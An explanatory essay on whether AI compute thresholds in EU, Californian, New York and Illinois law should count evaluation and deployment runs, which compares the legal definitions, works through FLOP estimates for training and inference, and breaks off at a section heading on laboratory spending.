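# Should AI compute thresholds count repeated evaluation and deployment runs?

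## Compute thresholds, reporting duties and the case for counting more

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law attaches a duty or a presumption to an AI model or its developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each written one into law, and all four refer to training, the computation used to make a model. After training, developers also use computation to test the model, apply it to their own code and research, and serve it to customers. The thresholds mostly leave out these later runs. Each is tiny compared with the training run, but a large company may perform billions of them. The question is whether developers should add these runs up and, if so, what purpose the total would serve.

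### Operations, training and runs

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers with fractional parts, such as 3.1 × 2.7. Engineers state the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the size of a job to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the three American state laws. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely run at their rated speed.

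Training a model means setting or changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a typical step, a developer feeds the model a sentence with the last word missing, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the parameters to make the next guess slightly closer. Inference means running the model while the parameters stay fixed, as when a user asks for the capital of Peru and gets an answer.

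Evaluation and deployment runs both consist of inference but have different purposes. Developers use evaluation runs to measure something about a model, for example by giving it 200 chemistry questions and scoring the answers. In a deployment run, someone uses the model to get work done. Deployment can be external, such as a shop's chatbot handling a customer's refund, or internal, such as the developer using the model to look for a bug in its own software. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, whether in training, evaluation or deployment.

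Aggregation means adding up the compute of separate runs for a model, a task, a developer or a facility over a stated period. These totals can grow quickly. Suppose one answer takes 10^15 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that threshold in 100 days.

### What triggers a duty, and what the duty contains

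Debates about compute and regulation often merge the question of what should place a developer under a duty with the question of what a developer already under a duty should have to report.

Road safety rules separate what triggers a duty from what must be recorded. In Europe, a heavy lorry must generally carry a tachograph, a device that records driving hours. The lorry's weight determines whether the rule applies, and inspectors check the hours. Driving hours would not work as the trigger because nobody knows them until the lorry has been on the road, but they are still useful to inspectors.

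California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also separates what triggers its duties from what they require (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The trigger is training compute above 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The law's duties therefore extend to internal deployment, even though no amount of internal deployment brings a developer under the law.

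The transparency report does not have to include a compute figure. Legislators could require one without changing the 10^26 trigger. New York might not even need a new statute, because its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The wording is broad, though nobody has yet tested whether it covers compute totals.

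The two questions also call for different standards of proof. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. It lists which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be as separate design choices. A compute total could therefore be worth reporting as evidence even if it would be a poor legal trigger.

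### Why regulators chose training compute

The most systematic defence of training compute comes from a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The American and European thresholds already existed by then, so the paper defends the choice of training compute but doesn't record how officials made it.

Their central reason is that training compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. More compute gives lower loss, and lower loss tends to come with greater ability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it malfunctions, and people are likely to use it more widely and rely on it more heavily. The link between loss and ability is looser than the link between compute and loss. *The Role of Compute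 Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

A developer can also estimate training compute before the run starts and calculate it before release, so a regulator can learn about a model before the public can use it. A company that rents out chips can verify how much compute a customer used without the customer disclosing proprietary details. Because the cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, a high threshold spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. Heim and Koessler add that the figure is easy to calculate and hard to game, since a developer who trains with less compute will generally end up with a weaker model.

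That last claim has drawn objections. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a think-tank critique of current definitions, points out that developers can derive a small model from a large one. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but expect this to erode a threshold gradually.

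They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter, not as a measure of risk. They call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks", and some models above the line will be harmless while some below it will be dangerous. A model that crosses the line gets a closer look through notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. An objection to training compute therefore has to show that the figure's omissions let through models that deserved a closer look, or catch many that did not. Showing that the figure omits something relevant to risk is not enough, because a filter omits a great deal by design.

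California's statute includes similar criteria. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Anyone who wants California to count inference compute toward the threshold would have to address those criteria.

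### The thresholds and their status in December 2026

- European Union: 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this figure falls under a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 51 of the AI Act, and so of systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not warrant it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The article has applied since 2 August 2025.
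- California: 10^26 operations. Legislators enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary.
- New York: 10^26 operations, with the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
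- Illinois: 10^26 operations and $500 million again, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Large developers must publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors from 2028.
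- United States, Executive Order 14110: 10^26 operations, no longer in force. President Biden's order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in any jurisdiction. Developers above it had to notify the government of their training plans, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

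The order also set a second threshold, which required owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity, measured in operations per second, to report them. Heim and Koessler note that such a rule applies to possession of hardware that can be used for deployment as well as training. American regulation has therefore covered inference compute once before, but indirectly, through the hardware rather than by adding up runs.

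The EU figure is the least settled of the four. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions no change to the threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives it as 10^25.

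The American state laws differ more in their duties than in their scope. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all of them include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with Illinois adding audits. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would also put the 10^26 threshold into federal law. However, the federal executive actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

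The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration chose when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The case for adding up the runs

According to the same critique, reasoning models, which produce long stretches of intermediate work before they answer, spend much of their compute on each query, so a figure for training alone misses a growing part of what goes into their performance. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that Congress should define frontier models by their capabilities. Another possible response is to keep compute as the measure and count more of it. That response depends on three premises.

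1. Comparable amounts: taken together, evaluation and deployment runs use compute and energy on the scale of a training run.
2. Comparable effect: this compute adds to a model's capability, or to the risk it poses, as training compute does.
3. Attribution and measurement: someone can say whose total each run belongs to, and can measure and check that total.

Supporters of counting deployment runs can cite *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* on the amount of compute involved. A single request needs far less compute than a training run, but for a system with very many users the cumulative total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. To argue that this compute affects risk, supporters can point to reasoning models, and to the greater opportunity for harm from a model running in a million copies than from one that nobody runs. They can also argue that the compute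 is measurable, since a developer serving a model from its own data centres should have the records.

Heim and Koessler apply similar tests to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, and would exclude even that compute. They argue that the amount is small, usually around 1% of the main run and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also argue that no scaling law links it to performance, and that measuring it is impractical because developers, often downstream ones, fine-tune models so many times. But they grant that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Evidence that the amount of compute is small therefore does not establish that its effect is small.

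An aggregate threshold needs all three premises, but a reporting duty needs only a measurable figure and a reason to collect it. Even if a compute total revealed nothing about capability, it might show how much electricity a developer needs or how heavily the developer relies on its own models.

The main argument against counting compute from repeated runs is that running a model, unlike training it, leaves its parameters unchanged. Every later copy inherits the changes made in training, but a model that has answered a billion queries has the same capabilities it had before the first. On this view, a cumulative total mostly measures popularity, so a threshold based on it would cover a modest model with a huge audience and miss a dangerous one that few people had used.

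The total including evaluation and deployment runs would also be known only after those runs had taken place, so a developer could not tell in advance whether the law applied. Heim and Koessler find the same problem with another measure of use, the number of users. They favor it as a supplement to training compute because it would catch the most widely used models, but reject it as an initial filter because no one can count users before deployment.

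Companies that did not build a model often do much of the computing involved in running it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm which only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York's law. If regulators added such a firm's runs to the original developer's total, the developer would be responsible for computing that it does not perform and may not see. If they left those runs out, two identical models with identical use could have very different totals, depending on who owned the servers.

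## What the rules in force count as training compute

European law already counts some small, repeated runs toward training compute. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute includes the computation used for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training (the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and help courts interpret it.

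The recital counts synthetic data generation as training compute, even though it is inference. Synthetic data is text, code or images that a model produces and a developer then uses for training. If a developer has a model write ten million worked maths problems, all ten million inference runs count toward the total of the model trained on those problems. Whether a run counts under the European rule therefore depends on its purpose and timing, not on whether it is training or inference.

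### The Commission's annex

The recital leaves most of the detail open, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplies much of it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

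As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples because it thinks training methods change too quickly for a complete list. Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, whether in pre-training or fine-tuning. If a developer merges the parameters of several models, or starts a new model from an old one's parameters, the compute used to produce those earlier parameters also counts.

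Providers must count the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A forward pass is one run of an input through the model to produce an output. Rejected samples count too. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those ten.

Providers may leave out:

- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), where these are purely diagnostic and do not enhance capabilities.
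- Research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. This covers exploratory projects that lead to a more efficient training technique, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards.
- The training of a parent model, or teacher, used in distillation.
- The training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.
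- The generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data.
- The repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory.

Some of these omissions could be very large. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a small model. The small model's total includes the compute the teacher used to generate training examples, but none of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. The European count therefore has the distillation gap that the Center for Data Innovation complains about. Read literally, the exemption for public data would also let a developer exclude the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset by publishing the dataset, although its competitors could then use the data too.

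Rejected samples count toward training compute, but failed experiments do not. A developer that keeps one sample in 100 counts the compute for all 100, while one that keeps none and writes the exercise off as a failure counts nothing. The Commission's reasoning supports this distinction, since the compute in a failed experiment contributed nothing to the model. However, a developer may not know whether a batch counts until it has decided what to do with the results.

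The annex uses the wide definition only for systemic risk, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission applies this narrower definition at a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A single model can therefore have two training-compute figures under the same guidelines.

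### A total that stays open after release

A provider must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

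The Commission defines that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including all later development by the same provider or on its behalf, even after the model has gone on sale. Under this reading, training after release adds to the same total, although the recital's phrase "prior to deployment" might suggest that counting stops at release. This partly answers the worry that a developer cannot know a cumulative total in advance, because European law already allows for a total that may pass the threshold late and deals with it through monitoring and a deadline.

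According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its own provider adds 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. A customer that performs the same run takes on no provider's obligations, because the run uses only 31% of the original compute.

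The European Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, but it does not seem to have done so. Its page for them still listed the same documents in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. These dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version, because the update describes the content of the 2025 text, including the 10^23 threshold.

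### The American wording

California's SB 53 counts the original training run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes). A developer that builds its next model on the parameters of its last one must therefore include the earlier model's compute, much as under the Commission's annex.

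Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning, but recital 111 does not. On a natural reading, the computing for reinforcement learning includes the rollouts, because without them there is nothing to score. If so, California also counts a large class of repeated runs.

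SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the compute used to generate the ten million maths problems would count in Europe but might not in California. A developer could argue that generating a dataset is separate from the training run that later uses it. A regulator could reply that the developer generated the data only for that run. The statute also has no list of exclusions like the annex's, although an evaluation that doesn't change a model can hardly be a "material modification" of it.

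New York and Illinois probably count training compute in a similar way, because the three laws appear to be coordinated, but some definitions may differ even though the main duties agree. New York's law excludes firms that only build on other developers' models, so compute inherited from an earlier model will mostly matter there to companies that extend their own models.

### A rival test

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to decide what counts. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, by members of a pool of outside experts whose advice also informed the guidelines. Its four authors include Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 defence of training compute. The study presents their views, not the Commission's.

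Under their test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. Other computation does not count.

The second question is meant to catch work that developers cannot separate from training. The main example given is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. At each move, its neural network proposed promising options, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explored how the game might continue from them to find a better choice. The program adjusted the network's parameters to bring its proposals closer to that choice, then used the improved network to play the next games.

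The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. These figures give a ratio of 540, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to the two that Erben and colleagues state. A count limited to parameter updates would have included less than 0.2% of the compute spent on each move. For a project that used 10^25 FLOP in the same proportions, that count would be only about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

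Erben and colleagues count the search as training compute because the positions reflected the network's ability at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different network. The Commission's general rule gives the same result, since the only purpose of the search was to improve the program. However, AlphaGo Zero would fall outside the European rules on general-purpose models because it could only play Go. This case is probably the best argument for aggregating at least some repeated runs, because each search was tiny but together the searches accounted for nearly all of the computation that made the program strong.

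### The 20 percent rule

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let a provider skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute. The provider would have to certify that these operations stayed below that limit. The regulator could still require the provider to count a particular technique if it seemed risky.

The 20% figure comes from measurement error. The two common ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, gave results that differed by an average factor of about 1.4 across 23 estimates. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two, which lies a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, from each. They round that 18% gap up to 20%. In their view, anything smaller can't be distinguished from measurement error and matters little for thresholds that work in orders of magnitude.

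That is reasonable for a threshold on total compute, but less so for one meant to track capability, and the study contains evidence against its own rule. It describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B, an open model, on pairs of better and worse answers. This step used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training, yet the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 during it. The developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used around 20% of the compute budget on the later training that improved the model's reasoning. A slightly smaller version of that step could have gone untracked unless the regulator asked about it.

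The Commission did not adopt the exemption. Providers may use any estimation method if they judge, to the best of their ability, that the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The margin allows for imprecision and does not permit providers to leave anything out, although near the threshold it may have a similar effect. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

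The two approaches also differ on combined models. A developer might combine ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into a single larger system in which different parts handle different inputs. The annex counts the compute behind all the parameters, which totals 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because they expect such a system to draw mostly on abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators revisit it if anyone does.

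### The dispute over synthetic data

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data that developers can reuse. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Their main reason is that a finished dataset is separate from any one training run. A developer can store it and train other models on it, as with a collection of human writing, and nobody counts the effort of writing the books in a training set. They also doubt that anyone could measure the compute consistently. One developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, while another might generate 100 and keep the top 1%, so similar-looking examples would take very different amounts of compute. The compute figures may also be unavailable. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model answers, was built using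 17 models, many of them closed systems whose owners do not disclose their compute.

Microsoft raised a related objection while the Commission was still working on the guidelines. Its position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track this compute. The paper names no author, but Germany's lobby register lists it among the statements filed by Microsoft Deutschland GmbH (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026). Microsoft sent it to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the Commission's public consultation had closed and a week before the Commission showed member states an earlier version of the guidelines.

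Microsoft argues that the compute spent on generating synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. It says that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in that mix, and that isolating the compute behind the portion that does is technically infeasible. In the same paper, Microsoft still describes training compute as the more practical measure for now, partly because providers have to track it for other purposes under the Act, such as calculating energy consumption.

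The Commission kept the requirement but changed other parts of the draft. It raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text. The guidelines contain no direct reply to Microsoft, but the rule on rejected samples serves as one, because a developer that has to count everything it generated doesn't need to work out which part it kept. It needs only the total for the batch, which it should be able to estimate from its hardware records or from the amount of text the model produced.

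This deals with the tracing problem, but it can count the same compute toward several models. If a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on a private dataset and uses it to train five models, a literal reading of the annex adds 10^24 FLOP to each model's total. That is defensible for a threshold that applies to each model separately, because each model benefited from the data, but a developer-wide total would wrongly include the same operations five times.

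Microsoft's objection is stronger when the data comes from another company's model. A developer that buys ten million answers through an online service can count the words it received but doesn't know how many operations produced them, so its estimate could be off by more than the 30% margin. The JRC and Microsoft have a point here, but it supports a standard method for estimating the compute behind purchased data more than it supports excluding all synthetic data.

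### Four borderline cases

**Reinforcement-learning rollouts** count under both tests. In a typical run, the model might attempt each of 100,000 coding problems 16 times, a grader would score the 1.6 million rollouts, and the developer would use the scores to update the model's parameters. The Commission's annex does not mention rollouts by name, but they contribute to capability in the same way as private synthetic data, and the reasoning about rejected samples suggests that unsuccessful attempts count too. The answer to Erben and colleagues' second question is yes, because the rollouts depend on the model's current state. They would also count the compute used to run a fixed model that scores the rollouts, but not the compute used to train it. The annex also excludes the training of a reward model. It has no specific rule for the compute used to run one, which probably counts under the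 general rule.

**Customer conversations that later become training data** are much harder to classify. When a chatbot answers a customer's question about a spreadsheet, that is a deployment run. Six months later, the provider may select the conversation for fine-tuning the model. The answer is then private, machine-written training data, and the annex says to count the forward passes that generated such data, "including discarded data".

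Read literally, this could include a great deal of compute. The service in the earlier example has 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day, and each answer takes 10^15 FLOP. If the provider trains on a million of those answers, generating them took 10^21 FLOP, or 0.01% of the European threshold. If it must also count every answer it didn't select from a month of conversations, the total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold.

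The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasoning. In its example, the developer had to generate 100 samples to obtain the best ten. A chatbot provider would have answered its billion questions a day even if it had not taken a million training examples from them. The recital also refers to activities intended to enhance the model, while these answers were intended to help customers. The rules are probably best read as counting at most the selected conversations, and perhaps not even those. But a provider that deliberately used its free service to collect training data would have a weaker case, and the annex offers little guidance on mixed motives.

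Under the JRC test, the compute used for the conversations normally does not count as training compute. The conversations did not update any parameters when they took place, and the provider can store them and use them to train any model. If the provider continuously updated the model from its latest conversations, the second question would be harder to answer, because the data would depend on the model's current state and feed directly back into it.

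**A discarded experiment** counts under neither test. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to try a new model design, then abandons it because it performs badly. The Commission excludes this compute because it helps the final model only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues regard abandoned branches as adding to the field's general knowledge, much like the published work that every developer draws on.

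The exclusion applies only if the developer discards the results. If it uses the abandoned model's parameters as the starting point for another model, the 10^24 FLOP counts under the annex. If it keeps only some training examples that the abandoned model generated, the compute used to generate them counts, but the compute used to train that model probably doesn't. Under the JRC test, reusable examples would add nothing to the total.

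How the rules treat **an evaluation used to choose a checkpoint** depends heavily on how "diagnostic" is read. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. A developer might save 20, run the same coding and safety tests on each, and release the one with the best results. The tests don't change any parameters, but because of them the released model is better than one picked at random.

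The Commission names evaluations as an example of what providers may leave out, so most providers would presumably exclude these. But the exemption covers only "purely diagnostic" processes that do not enhance capabilities, and choosing the best of 20 checkpoints arguably enhances the product. It also resembles the synthetic data example, in which a developer generates many candidates and keeps the best. A provider could answer that the evaluations didn't create any of the checkpoints, and that the compute used to train all 20 is already in the total because they come from one continuous run. That seems the stronger argument, but the text doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

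The answer is clearer under Erben and colleagues' questions. The tests don't count, because they produce scores that the developer doesn't train on. They would count if the developer used the scores to decide what the model should learn next, for example by adding geometry problems after a poor geometry result. Erben and colleagues list this kind of data selection, based on the model's current performance, among the processes that count. Two evaluation runs could therefore use the same questions and the same amount of compute, and only the one whose scores were used to guide further training would count toward the total.

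## How much compute repeated runs use beside a training run

The case for adding up runs starts from the premise that evaluation and deployment runs together use about as much compute as training. Engineers have two rules of thumb for roughly estimating the compute of any run from the model's size and the amount of text it processes. They measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words.

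### The cost of a token

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations are why running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about 2 of these, the same as in inference, and the backward pass takes about 4. The backward pass goes through the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) in reverse order and does two calculations at each layer, each taking about 2 FLOP per parameter. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer.

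Both rules count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. Running it therefore takes about 10^10 FLOP per token. An estimate based on all 117 billion would be about 23 times as high.

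The two rules together show when inference catches up with training. If N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model processes afterwards, then:

- Training compute = 6 × N × D
- Inference compute = 2 × N × T

Inference has used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (T = 3 × D), regardless of the model's size.

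### A worked example

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each token the model processes afterwards takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so inference has used as much compute as training after 45 trillion tokens.

Suppose the developer evaluates this model on 1,000 tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and repeats each task 10 times because results vary between attempts. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the whole evaluation takes a billion tokens and 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/45,000 of the training compute. The developer would have to run this evaluation every day for about 123 years to use as much compute as the training run.

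Suppose the developer also serves the model to customers, who use one trillion tokens a day. Serving then takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, which adds up to as much compute as training after 45 days and about eight times as much after a year. If the European total included serving, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP after five days on the market. The chatbot service described earlier, with 100 million users and 10^24 FLOP a day, would use as much compute as this training run in nine days.

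How soon total inference compute equals training compute also depends on how the developer split the training budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed training budget produces the best model at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. The example model was trained on 150 tokens per parameter. With the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer following the Chinchilla ratio would train a model with about 270 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, and inference compute would equal training compute after about 16 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion.

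Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are training smaller models on more tokens than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, and that model size relative to that optimum is falling by about half every 15 months. A smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, which matters mostly if people use it a lot. The trend is therefore indirect evidence that developers expect inference to take a lot of compute.

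### Long contexts, caching and idle hardware

The 2-FLOP rule underestimates compute for long texts because most language models compare each new token with all the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text grows. A conventional model with 80 layers, each 10,240 numbers wide, has about 100 billion parameters. Over a 100,000-token rollout, the comparisons would add about 80% to its compute. The example evaluation would then use 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 25,000 of the training run. Many newer models restrict the comparisons, so their increase would be smaller.

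Token counts can also make inference look larger than it is. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and usually sends the model the whole history of the task at each step. Suppose it takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends up at 100,000 tokens, but the agent has sent 2.55 million in total. A provider can avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing, intermediate results from earlier steps. With perfect caching, the model processes only the 100,000 new tokens, so a compute estimate based on all the tokens sent would be about 25 times too high.

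Idle hardware raises the cost of each operation without changing the number of operations. When a model writes text, its chips spend much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. They do more work per second in training, where they process many tokens at once. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in the main part of training. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, they assume 5% to 20%, though their appendix gives 1% to 10%.

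Their cost formula uses an Nvidia H800, a chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour and 25% of rated speed, training the example model costs about $20 million. If the same chips reach 10% of rated speed when serving customers, serving a trillion tokens a day costs about $1.1 million a day. Serving then matches training in dollars after 18 days, but takes 45 days to match it in FLOP. Most available data on how laboratories use compute measures spending, so it probably overstates inference's share of FLOP.

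Hardware and software for running models are also improving quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Token volumes can therefore grow considerably faster than the stock of chips.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A single large project can involve far more inference than a typical evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

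If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours and each processed 50 tokens a second, together they would process about 160 billion tokens. On the example model, that would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.35% of the training compute.

That figure is an illustration, because the speed is assumed and OpenAI's model may be much larger or smaller than the example. A larger model wouldn't change the percentage if the number of training tokens stayed the same, since training and running the agents would both need more compute by the same factor. A higher speed would raise the percentage, to 3.5% of the training compute at 500 tokens a second per agent. At the original 50 tokens a second, the agents would have to work continuously for nearly three years to match the training run.

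*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster on AI governance by Caparelli Piochi, says that one agent's task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and that total inference compute "can far exceed" the compute used to train the model. By the same arithmetic, a task with 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP on the example model, so matching training would require 15 million such tasks. A popular product could reach that number in a few weeks, but even an ambitious research project would run far fewer.

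### How laboratories divide their spending

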